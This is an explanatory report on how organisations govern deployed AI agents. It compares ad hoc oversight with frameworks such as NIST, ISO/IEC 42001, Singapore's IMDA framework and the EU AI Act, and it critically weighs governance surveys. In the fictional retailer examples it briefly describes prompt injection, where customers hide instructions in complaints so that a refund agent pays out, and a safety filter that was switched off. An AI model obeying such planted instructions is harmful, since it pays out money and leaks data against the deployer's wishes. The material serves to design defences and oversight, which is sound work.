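# How organisations govern deployed AI agents: formal frameworks and ad hoc oversight

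## What it means to govern a deployed agent

AI agent governance is the set of rules, responsibilities and controls an organisation uses to direct its AI agents and answer for what they do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and taking actions as well as producing text. Companies now run agents that issue refunds, screen job applicants, change software and approve spending. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI can act on its own (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026).

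Governing such agents starts with knowing which ones exist. The organisation then has to decide what each agent may access or change, who answers for it, how someone would notice a fault, and how to stop it. Some organisations leave all this to the team that runs the agent. Others write common rules and require evidence that teams have followed them.

### What an agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

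Most current agents are a language model running in a loop. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, and calls the software that keeps it running the "harness". The model produces each step as text. The harness carries it out by calling a tool, such as a database query or a payment service, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next one. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. The sequence is not fixed in advance, so a second run of the same task may take a different route.

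A chatbot only produces text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. To count as an agent in the index, a product needed write access to a computer and the ability to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. The distinction is blurry in practice. ChatGPT Agent handles both simple questions and website purchases in the same window, and users may not foresee which requests will have real consequences.

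A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a category, such as a credit score, and a person or another program decides what happens next. Testers can run it on thousands of past cases and compare its answers with what happened. According to *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), companies deploy traditional models to forecast or classify, while vendors market agents as replacements for employees or as large additions to what employees can do. An agent that screens applicants may well use a score, but it also opens the application, looks things up, updates the candidate's record and writes to the candidate. Any of those steps can go wrong even when the score is good.

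To do any of this an agent must hold permissions. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps without a person's involvement. A software agent that can read any file it likes but write to none has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space. One that can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step, has a larger action-space and less autonomy. The organisation chooses how much autonomy to allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats the "allowed autonomy level" as a matter of how much accountability an organisation will take on, separate from what the agent is able to do. It also gives weight to whether people can undo the result, since a command to an industrial chemical process may not be reversible in the way a coding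 agent's change to a repository is.

Checks on single outputs miss problems that arise from a combination of steps. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and later sends an email outside the company. Each step may be proper on its own, but together they may leak data. Memory makes this worse, because an agent that reads a malicious attachment, acts on it and stores what it read will carry the fault into later tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system without memory could not have this kind of fault.

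Finally, an agent's behaviour can change while its name and purpose stay the same. A supplier may update the underlying model, a colleague may rewrite a line of the instructions, or a tool may gain a new function. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) therefore sets out a minimum for small and medium-sized companies that includes change management for prompts, models, tools and the sources an agent retrieves from. If an agent was tested in March and its model changed in June, somebody has to know about the change and judge whether the test still counts.

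### Developers and deployers

The developer builds an agent, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, whether it built the agent or bought it. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, a "provider" under the Act develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes, and one company can be both provider and deployer.

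In practice, more parties than these two affect the result. IMDA's chain runs from the model's developer through platform providers, toolmakers and application builders to the deployer and its users, and IMDA holds the deployer accountable for what its agents do. This is demanding because the deployer often sees little of what it is accountable for. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, on which business customers assemble agents from templates. They call the finished agent a joint product of the platform and the customer, since the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. Deployers also cannot count on finding safety information before they adopt a product. As of the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

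Toolkits for building agents also provide only some of the necessary controls. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, OpenAI's Agents SDK includes checks on inputs and outputs and can trace what an agent did, but the deployer still has to add enforcement on individual actions and a way to narrow permissions when one agent hands a task to another.

A fictional online retailer illustrates both ways of acquiring an agent. It has 60 agents, and each takes 200 consequential actions per working day, meaning actions that move money, alter a record that others rely on, or affect what happens to a person. Two of these agents will serve as examples throughout. The first, which the company bought from a vendor, screens job applicants. It compares each application with the job description and either passes the candidate to a recruiter or sends a rejection. The second, which the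 company built on a commercial model, handles refund requests. It reads each complaint, looks up the order, applies the refund rules, and pays or declines. The company is the deployer of both.

Sixty agents is a modest number compared with the average of 1,661 that enterprises expected to have by 2027 in an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, according to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*. That figure is a forecast, and a few very large firms can greatly raise an average like this.

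### Ad hoc oversight and formal frameworks

Suppose the invented company lets each team look after its own agents. The customer service manager reads twenty refund conversations every Friday and adjusts the agent's instructions when something looks wrong. The recruitment team asked the vendor for a bias report before buying the screening agent, read it, and filed it. These are examples of ad hoc oversight, in which each team chooses and carries out checks for its own agents, without common rules. Collibra's *Enterprise AI governance*, a vendor publication, describes the same habits more critically, as informal reviews and "tribal knowledge" about which model does what.

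This kind of ad hoc oversight has some advantages. The manager can recognise a bad refund better than any central committee could, and the Friday reading took no effort to set up. But the reading stops when the manager goes on holiday, and nobody else in the company may know about it. The recruitment team has no routine for finding out when the vendor changes the model, so the report in the drawer may no longer describe the agent in use.

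A formal framework consists of written rules that apply to all of an organisation's agents, with named owners, required steps and evidence that the steps were taken. IMDA published a case study of one at MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees. MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, what data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. The lowest levels go through a light process. Agents in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those above them go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate. MSD does not yet allow the highest levels and is first installing software that enforces policy while agents run. By default, it also confines agents built into vendors' products to those products. The case study describes the framework's design but gives no results, so it doesn't show how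 well the framework works.

Under rules like these, the refund agent could not go live until someone had entered it in an agent register (a list of every agent in use, with its owner, purpose, permissions and risk level) and completed the steps required for its risk level. The Friday reading might well continue, but it would now have an owner, a deputy and a record.

Most real arrangements lie between these two extremes. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent and first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests by itself, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. These rules are written down and produce evidence, but in the case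 study that Dayos gave IMDA they govern only one agent. Another company might be strict about payments but casual about hiring. If a company has a framework on paper but doesn't apply it, its oversight is still ad hoc in practice.

Surveys divide this scale differently. Box's *Control* (2026), a software vendor's survey report, uses labels that run from "ad hoc or developing" to "established or advanced". Deloitte looks for "mature" governance, which includes clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails that record the full chain of actions. A company with a well-written policy but no logs could honestly call its governance "established" without meeting Deloitte's description of "mature".

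### Monitoring, risk assessment, audit and assurance review

Terms such as "assessment" and "audit" cause similar confusion. The Harris Poll's September 2025 survey of technology decision-makers for Collibra combined "regular AI risk assessments and audits" in a single item. Respondents could select it whether their team fills in a form before launch or has its agents independently examined every year.

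A risk assessment is a judgement, made before deployment or after a change, of what harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The AI Act also defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). For the refund agent, severity depends on how much it can pay out and whether the company can get the money back. Likelihood depends on how much freedom the agent has and how exposed it is to text from outsiders. The refund agent's exposure is considerable because customers write the complaints.

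Monitoring happens while the agent runs, and the people who run it usually do it. In the first version of its framework, from January 2026, IMDA suggested automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failed tool calls. The retailer might set one for a sudden jump in refunds per hour. These alerts catch only what somebody thought to look for. If the refund rules are unfair to some customers, the agent can follow them for a year without setting off an alert.

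In an audit, someone outside the team that runs an agent examines the agent, or the way agents are governed, against stated criteria. An auditor might draw 300 past refund decisions and compare each with the company's written refund policy. At Dayos, a reviewer examines a selection of the agent's automatic actions every two weeks, and the company calls this an audit. It fits the definition here only if the reviewer is outside the team that runs the agent; otherwise it is monitoring.

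In an assurance review, internal or outside reviewers formally check whether a deployment and its controls work as claimed. If the refund team says that large refunds wait for a manager's approval, the reviewers submit a large refund and see whether it waits. One examination can serve as both an audit and an assurance review, and organisations use the terms loosely. An assurance review is easier to distinguish from a written policy. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives about both formal assurance reviews and policies, and Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, interprets the results to mean that a policy nobody has tested in operation is only documentation.

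### The claim that ad hoc governance fails at scale

A survey by Collibra found that monitoring for bias was more common than formal governance policies. In late October 2025, Felix Van de Maele, the company's chief executive, argued to the trade news site CIO Dive that proper monitoring depends on having real policies and frameworks. Without them, he said, monitoring becomes ad hoc, which "might be okay to start with, but then, at scale, it doesn't work."

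Collibra sells governance software, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in this claim. He gave no number for "scale", though Collibra elsewhere contrasts five pilot projects with fifty systems in production. The claim is still worth taking seriously because it is plausible and because, even on his account, a small organisation may not need a framework yet.

The invented company shows how it could be right. Suppose that one in every thousand consequential actions is wrong. With five agents, the company takes 1,000 such actions a day and gets one wrong, and the few people involved probably talk to each other. With 60 agents, it takes 12,000 and gets twelve wrong. Yet each agent still errs only about once a week, so each team sees roughly what it saw before. If a model update causes a fault in forty agents at once, forty teams may each notice a small oddity, but nobody is responsible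 for connecting them. Kaptein and colleagues argue that some violations cannot be attributed to any single agent. In their example, a bank's advisory agent and its trading agent each stay within their permissions but together carry restricted information across a legally required barrier. Only someone who can see both agents' actions could catch the violation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how often they happen.

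There are also reasons to doubt Van de Maele's claim. Chris Mixter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said at a conference the week before Van de Maele's interview that companies already know most of what they need to do to secure AI. If Mixter is right, a company with good access controls and change management could extend them to agents and write few new rules. Those older controls are themselves formal, so this wouldn't justify ad hoc oversight, but the company would need a much smaller framework than a governance vendor might suggest. Formal rules also fail when teams bypass them. In EY's survey, as Neely reports it, 47% of respondents acknowledged that their organisation had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. A fair test of Van de Maele's claim therefore has to compare ad hoc oversight with frameworks as people follow them in practice, including when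 they face deadlines.

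## How many organisations have a framework, and how far to trust the surveys

Nearly all large American companies report having an AI policy, but only about a fifth to a third of organisations report governing their agents well. These figures come from surveys in which one person usually answers for a whole organisation, and most of the sponsors sell governance software or advice. Surveys are still the main evidence on how common formal frameworks are, so readers need to know who was surveyed and what they were asked.

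### The main surveys

Just over 300 technology decision-makers responded to Collibra's September 2025 survey. According to CIO Dive, three in five said their business monitors AI for bias, fairness and transparency, and more than half said it conducts regular risk assessments and audits. Fewer than half had formal governance policies and frameworks, and 47% trained employees in governance and compliance.

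Some of these businesses must therefore monitor their AI without a formal policy. If every business with a policy also monitors, those monitoring without one make up a little over a tenth of the sample (60% minus just under 50%). If fewer do, the share could be as large as half. The survey is good evidence that ad hoc oversight exists but only weakly indicates how common it is. Most of the businesses were also still exploring agents, so many of their answers probably describe AI in general.

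In a survey published in January 2026, Deloitte asked 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries specifically about agents. All of them were directly involved in their organisation's AI programme. Only 21% said their organisation has a mature model for governing agents, although 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

Respondents to a question like Deloitte's must judge for themselves whether their governance is mature. For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey instead surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 and scored their answers on its own four-level scale, from basic practices to a comprehensive programme. About 30% of organisations reached level three or higher for controls on agents, one of five areas scored separately, and results were similar for AI strategy and for governance in general. A common scale gives respondents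 less room to define maturity generously, but the scores still depend on what they report about their own organisations.

Researchers at Drexel University's business school surveyed more than 500 data professionals. *Companies are already using agentic AI to make decisions* (Anandarajan, 2026), republished by Stuff, reports that 41% of organisations use agents in their daily operations and 27% say their governance frameworks are mature enough to monitor and manage such systems. Even if all of that 27% were daily users, another 14% of organisations, at least a third of the daily users, would be using agents under governance that they do not consider mature enough.

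EY's September 2026 survey produced a much higher figure. Of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued at more than $1 billion, 98% said their company has a formal AI governance policy, Neely reports. But 91% of the companies were piloting or deploying agents, and roughly half of those had not updated their governance for the risks of agents. So about 45% of the sample had both agents and governance adapted to them.

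The research company Censuswide put similar questions to more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. IBM's press release on the results, *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), reports that 54% said their organisations govern generative AI tools and agents under separate frameworks. Another 38% said they use one core framework for both and add controls for agents. So 92% claim to have some arrangement specific to agents, but only 37% say their governance is designed to scale as they deploy more of them.

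In IBM's survey, 54% of respondents have a separate framework for agents but only 35% run agents in production, so at least 19% have a framework with no agents in production for it to govern. Writing the rules first is sensible, but these organisations' rules have not yet been tested in production. Almost all respondents (98%) had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but when IBM asked who is responsible for bad outcomes from agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

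### Why 98% and 21% can both be true

Suppose the invented retailer has a two-page AI policy, which its lawyers wrote when employees began using chatbots. The policy forbids staff to paste customer data into outside tools and requires them to check what a chatbot writes before they use it, but it does not mention agents. The retailer could truthfully tell EY that it has a formal AI policy, which would place it in EY's 98%. It would not be in Deloitte's 21%, the group with a mature model for governing agents, because each team still sets its own agents' limits and nobody keeps a full record of what the agents do.

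Schellman, a firm that assesses and certifies companies' controls, surveyed 525 professionals in the United States who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI. In the survey, 57% said their organisation has a formal AI governance policy, and 27% described its programme as fully mature (O'Bannon, 2026, *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*). Because the same people answered both questions, differences in country, company size or date cannot explain the gap. It must come from the difference between having a policy and having a mature programme.

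Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026) also suggests what the less mature organisations lack. In its survey, 44% of organisations had documented procedures for AI incidents. Among organisations testing or running agents, 52% had defined when a person must oversee an agent or take over from it. Of the organisations with a formal acceptable-use policy, 28% still dealt with violations informally, case by case. A survey covering only written policies would count those organisations as governed.

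The table lists the main results in order of size. The figures generally fall as the claim becomes more demanding.

| What respondents said their organisation has | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A formal AI governance policy | 98% | EY, large US public companies, in Neely |
| A formal AI governance policy | 57% | Schellman, US professionals, in O'Bannon |
| Separate frameworks for generative AI and agents | 54% | IBM, Europe and the Middle East |
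| Formal AI policies and frameworks | Under 50% | Collibra, technology decision-makers, in CIO Dive |
| Governance designed to scale with agents | 37% | IBM, Europe and the Middle East |
| Level three or higher on agent controls | About 30% | McKinsey, several regions |
| A framework mature enough to manage agents | 27% | Drexel, data professionals, in Stuff |
| A fully mature AI governance programme | 27% | Schellman, US professionals, in O'Bannon |
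| A mature model for governing agents | 21% | Deloitte, 24 countries |

The figure is lower for an even stricter question. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 6% of respondents to a December 2026 survey by EY and Oxford Economics said they could monitor most or all of their agents, and detect and recover from faults in them.

Company size explains part of the spread. US public companies worth more than a billion dollars have lawyers, internal auditors and boards that expect written policies, so most of EY's sample was likely to report having them. Answers differed even among large companies in the survey of 3,600 decision-makers that Pogorelec describes. Of those with annual revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, 90% said they need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% of those above $5 billion. At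 the low end of the range, Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* mentions a poll by the accounting firm EisnerAmper in which 36.2% of respondents reported an AI policy, compared with 98% in EY's survey.

The survey questions also cover different technologies. EY's 98% refers to policies on AI of any kind, and the figure drops by about half when the question is whether the company has adapted its governance to agents. Even surveys on autonomous systems may define the technology differently. The Ponemon Institute defined agentic AI for its respondents as AI that can make decisions, take actions and learn by itself to reach specific goals. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) defines autonomous AI as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human capability. Few people would describe a refund agent that way. The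 same press release reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives at technology companies operate without formal approval or oversight, but this figure should not be taken to describe agents like the retailer's.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

The rise in formal policies across these surveys may not reflect growth in adoption, because each survey asked a different group. Collibra's figure was just under 50% among technology decision-makers in September 2025, Schellman's was 57% among US professionals in a range of AI roles in July 2026, and EY's was 98% among executives of billion-dollar public companies in September 2026. If EY had surveyed similar executives in 2025, the figure might already have been close to 98%.

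The figures on maturity vary less, but they don't show a trend either. AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk software, found in a July poll that 25% of organisations had fully implemented an AI governance programme, Accounting Today reports. Deloitte's later figure of 21% is not evidence of a decline, because Deloitte asked about agents and AuditBoard asked about AI.

The average score in McKinsey's AI trust maturity survey rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, but the two rounds differed. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the first round covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and scored four areas. The second covered about 500 organisations and added a fifth area, controls on agents. The rise may reflect real improvement in AI governance generally, or a change in who answered. The score for agent controls has no earlier figure to compare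 with.

Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, provides the closest thing to a time series. It found that 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether employees were using AI tools without permission, up from 6.3% a year earlier. Visibility may have worsened as AI use spread, or more respondents may have realised how little they could see all along.

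Small samples add uncertainty. About 184 of EY's 202 respondents were at companies piloting or deploying agents. Even if respondents had been selected at random, a result of "roughly half" from a group that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The same calculation for Deloitte's 21% gives about one and a half points. These margins account only for chance, and a large sample does not correct for who is missing from it. Every Deloitte respondent worked on an AI programme, so the survey does not cover companies that have no such programme but whose employees use agents.

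Measuring a trend would require asking the same kinds of organisation the same question in successive years. Questions about particular controls, such as whether a named person can stop each agent, would also help, because an organisation's idea of "mature" may change as its agents do.

### What respondents know about their own controls

All these results depend on respondents knowing what happens in their organisations. The Ponemon Institute's survey, sponsored by the software company OpenText, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Ponemon asked 1,878 IT and security practitioners whether their organisation has tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads. According to Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*, 65% of top executives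 said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians.

If the two groups work for similar organisations, many people in at least one of them are wrong. Executives may count a tool as soon as the company has paid for it. At the retailer, the head of IT might believe that a filter protects the refund agent from malicious text in customers' complaints, because the contract includes one. The engineer might know that a colleague turned the filter off in spring because it was blocking genuine complaints. Technicians can also be wrong, if they have never heard of a control that another team operates.

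Most of the other surveys rely on senior people. EY and IBM questioned senior decision-makers and executives, and Deloitte questioned leaders. If these respondents are as optimistic as Ponemon's executives, the true shares are lower than the published ones, but it is impossible to work out how much lower because the gap may differ from one control to another. Accounting Today's *Lack of governance coordination on AI costing companies* also describes research by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which leaders who share accountability for AI disagreed about how far autonomous systems expose their organisation to regulatory risk.

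EY tested executives' knowledge more directly in the summer of 2025, when it surveyed 975 top executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. EY's *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) reports that their organisations had, on average, put in place seven of the nine responsible-AI measures on EY's list. When asked to pick the appropriate controls for five AI risks, however, only 12% of the executives answered correctly on average. Chief risk officers, who are responsible for managing risk, did no better, at 11%. The UK figure was 17%, and the risks included breaking AI regulations, poor training data and security weaknesses that AI systems introduce (EY, 2025).

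An executive who cannot say which control fits a risk is poorly placed to report whether the company has the right controls. But the 12% figure may understate what executives know, because EY decided which answers were correct, and a nearly right answer would be marked wrong on a question that required several controls at once. Executives can also rely on specialists who know more than they do. The result is a reason to doubt what executives report about their companies' controls, but it doesn't show how good those controls are.

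Two surveys about audits show how much a question's wording can affect the result. In Schellman's survey, 74% of respondents believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. In early 2026 Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior business leaders in the US and found that 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. These findings are compatible, because someone who thinks their company would probably pass belongs in both groups.

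Some coverage overstated the survey results. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reported Grant Thornton's result as nearly eight in ten executives saying their company "couldn't pass" an audit, which is a much stronger claim than lacking full confidence that it would pass. The headline of O'Bannon's article on Schellman's survey claims that 74% of enterprises say they are ready for an audit and only 27% "actually are". The 27% is the share that called their own programme fully mature, so the headline treats a second self-assessment as fact. Nobody audited these organisations, and a company may well pass an audit without a fully mature programme.

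The surveys differ even more on how often AI goes wrong. About 8% of the organisations McKinsey surveyed reported an AI-related incident. Among the large American companies EY surveyed, 36% had had an incident with material negative effects, and 80% of the executives IBM surveyed said that an incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. In EY's 2025 survey, 99% of organisations reported financial losses from AI-related risks. Differences between companies could hardly explain so wide a range, so most of it probably comes from what each sponsor counted. IBM counted any decision error by an AI system as an incident, and EY's 2025 question about losses included setbacks to sustainability goals.

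The surveys agree much more closely on whether companies use agents at all. The share with agents in production or daily use is 35% in IBM's survey, 41% in Drexel's and 46% in Schellman's. In Ponemon's, 38% had fully or partly adopted them. The share that have at least piloted agents is 86% in Schellman's survey and 91% in EY's. Respondents can probably answer these questions more reliably because they don't have to decide what "mature" means.

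When executives say that controls cover all their company's agents, they can only be referring to the agents they know about. In EY's American survey, 26% of respondents said they could not detect unapproved agents, and Osterman Research found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for what such agents do. Others may wrongly believe they can see every agent.

Admissions that embarrass the respondent deserve somewhat more trust. In EY's American survey, 47% of executives said they knew of a bypassed review. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports this figure. Executives have little reason to invent bypassed reviews, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

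The surveys' sponsors also have an interest in the results. Collibra, IBM and AvePoint sell software for governing data or AI. Deloitte, McKinsey, EY and Grant Thornton sell advice, and Schellman sells assessments and certification. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises a service for companies that want to strengthen AI accountability. This doesn't make the numbers false, but these firms gain when readers conclude that governance is lagging, and they choose the questions, the threshold for "mature" and the headline figure. Respondents have the opposite incentive, since they would rather describe their own organisation as well run. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

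### What companies disclose

Researchers can read what companies publish instead of relying on one respondent's opinion. The largest study of this kind is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), from the AI Company Data Initiative. It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers selected the companies mainly by sector risk, market value and number of employees.

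For each company, the researchers gathered annual reports, governance and privacy policies and similar documents. A language model used these to fill in a standard questionnaire, with instructions to enter an answer only where a document stated it explicitly and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate field. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and the project invited companies to correct and add to their entries.

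The results are much lower than in the surveys. A good share of the companies reported an AI strategy (43.7%) or oversight of AI by the board or a committee (40%). But only 13% said they follow a formal governance framework, which leaves 87% that name none. Just 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, and 2.7% a formal register of their AI models. (The report also gives 28.7% as the share that follow a framework, but in the next sentence it puts the share that name none at nearly nine in ten, which fits only the 13%.)

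The 12.4% figure is the share of companies that disclosed a policy on human oversight, so the share that have one could be higher. The other 87.6% combines companies that said they have no policy with companies that did not specify, and the researchers coded unclear or incomplete disclosures as "insufficient information" so as not to assume that a practice was absent. If half of all companies had a policy and a quarter of those published it, the study would find 12.5%, almost the same as if only 12.4% had one and all of them published it.

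Companies have ordinary reasons for not publishing their internal rules. Describing what an agent may do and what triggers an alert could help an attacker. Many procedures never appear in an annual report because no investor has asked about them. If the retailer wrote an excellent framework for its 60 agents next month, a researcher who read only its public documents would find no change.

An earlier analysis by the same project also suggests that many policies stay unpublished. Of the US companies among the 1,000 it covered, only 38% had published AI policies, according to Thomson Reuters, while 98% of respondents to EY's survey said they have one. The 60-point gap is large, but the samples differ, so it doesn't measure how many policies are unpublished.

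A company's failure to mention a framework is still weak evidence that it has none, because companies like to advertise good practice and one that has published an AI strategy could easily add a sentence about human oversight. Among the companies with a strategy, only about 27% also named a governance framework. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that companies worth $50 billion or more were nearly twice as likely to report an AI strategy as those worth less than $2 billion. Large companies may well have better governance, but they also have more staff to write about it, so differences in reporting could overstate differences in governance.

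The study also uses "framework" differently from the surveys, mostly to mean an outside standard or law that a company says it follows. Of the companies that named one, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, 12% a voluntary risk management guide from the US standards agency NIST, and 10% the international ISO/IEC standards. These citations don't show whether a company has its own rules about what its agents may do, because it can cite the AI Act without having any, or have strict rules for every agent and cite nothing. To find out, customers or investors will have to ask to see the rules and a record of the last time somebody applied them.

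## What a formal framework contains

A company writing rules for its agents can start from the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both cover all kinds of AI, while the framework from Singapore's IMDA is specifically for agents. All three are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk.

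### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's framework, published in January 2023, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To govern, a company sets policies, assigns responsibility, decides how much risk it will accept and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. To map, it works out what a particular system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, so that it can decide whether to go ahead. It then measures the risks by testing the system and tracking it in use. To manage them, it ranks them, decides what to do about each, and prepares to respond to incidents and to switch the system off if necessary.

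For the refund agent, the retailer might name the head of customer service as owner and set a limit on monthly losses from wrong refunds. The team would then list what could go wrong, such as a customer hiding instructions in a complaint. It might test the agent on 500 past complaints and find that the agent overpaid in 15. Someone would have to decide whether a 3% overpayment rate is acceptable and, if not, whether to cap payments, send doubtful cases to a person or postpone the launch.

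Following the NIST framework produces an inventory, test results and written decisions, provided someone keeps these records. NIST doesn't inspect companies or certify them against the framework, and companies can choose which parts to use, so a company that reports following it may have done all of this work for every agent or only held a single workshop.

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes the initiative as covering agents' identity and authorisation and the protocols they use to communicate. Identity matters because if the refund agent logs in to the payment system with a manager's account, the records can't show which of them made a payment. The initiative is a programme for developing standards, so a company can't adopt it as it can the 2023 framework.

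### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation directs its use of AI and corrects problems. The organisation first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. It then adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, and explains why it has left out any that the standard lists. It must also carry out internal audits, and senior managers must review the results.

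The records are more extensive than a company would need to say it follows NIST. At the retailer, they might include an impact assessment of the screening agent, an internal audit that found the vendor had changed the model without telling anyone, and the managers' decision that the next contract must require notice of such changes.

Outside bodies can check these records and certify the company, and they usually return every year. They certify the management system, not each agent's decisions, and only within the scope the company chose. A retailer that had only its software department certified could truthfully advertise the certificate while its recruiters used the screening agent without any rules. Few customers require such checks so far. In IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 13% said they require independent assurance or certification for third-party AI.

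### Singapore's framework for agents

The agentic AI framework from Singapore's IMDA has four parts, covering limits on the agent, human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of users. Singapore's digital ministry announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

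A company first judges whether a task suits an agent. It considers how complex the task is, how much error the task can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, and whether another company runs the agent. It also considers how much freedom the agent has, how exposed it is to text from outsiders, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

The retailer's two agents would raise different concerns. The retailer can usually correct a wrongly declined refund, but a good candidate rejected by the vendor's screening agent may never find out why and may soon take another job. The retailer can also see less of how that agent works. The framework therefore gives the retailer a reason to examine the screening agent closely, even though it looks less dangerous than one with access to a bank account.

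IMDA suggests that companies trace how untrusted data can move through a system. For the refund agent, the company would follow a complaint from the web form through the model to the payment tool, looking for points where hidden instructions could cause a payment. It would then remove tools and permissions the agent doesn't need. If the refund rules are simple enough, an ordinary program that follows fixed steps may work better than an agent.

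To keep people accountable, the company divides responsibility between its staff and its vendors, and decides which actions need a person's approval. It also checks that the approval process still works after some months, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily. The May version recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

The technical part includes testing whether an agent follows policy and uses its tools correctly, releasing it gradually, and monitoring it afterwards. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends building approval into the surrounding system where possible rather than relying on written instructions, which an agent may lose track of or an attacker may get round. Finally, the company tells users what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they remain responsible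 for. Staff also need to keep the skills to do the work themselves, so that if the refund agent failed, the retailer would still have people who could judge a complaint.

A company that did all this would have a risk assessment, a list of permissions, test results, and records of approvals and training. The framework does not include an outside check, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

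### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the law does not define "AI agent", that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models already cover agents, and that the high-risk rules apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. An amending regulation of July 2026 mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

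Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The screening agent falls under employment, as would a simple scoring model that ranked the same applicants. The refund agent falls under none of these areas, even though it may have more freedom to act. If the retailer used the same technology to decide which customers could buy on credit, the high-risk rules could well apply.

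An exception covers systems in these areas that pose no significant risk, but the provider must document why. An agent that rejects applicants without human involvement would be unlikely to qualify.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The table shows what they could mean if the retailer used its screening agent to hire in the EU.

| Duty | What the retailer might do |
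|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Use the agent only for the kinds of job the instructions cover |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out | Name a recruiter who can overturn rejections and stop the agent, and set aside time for this |
| Ensure that input data under the deployer's control is relevant and representative | Keep job descriptions accurate and remove requirements the job doesn't have |
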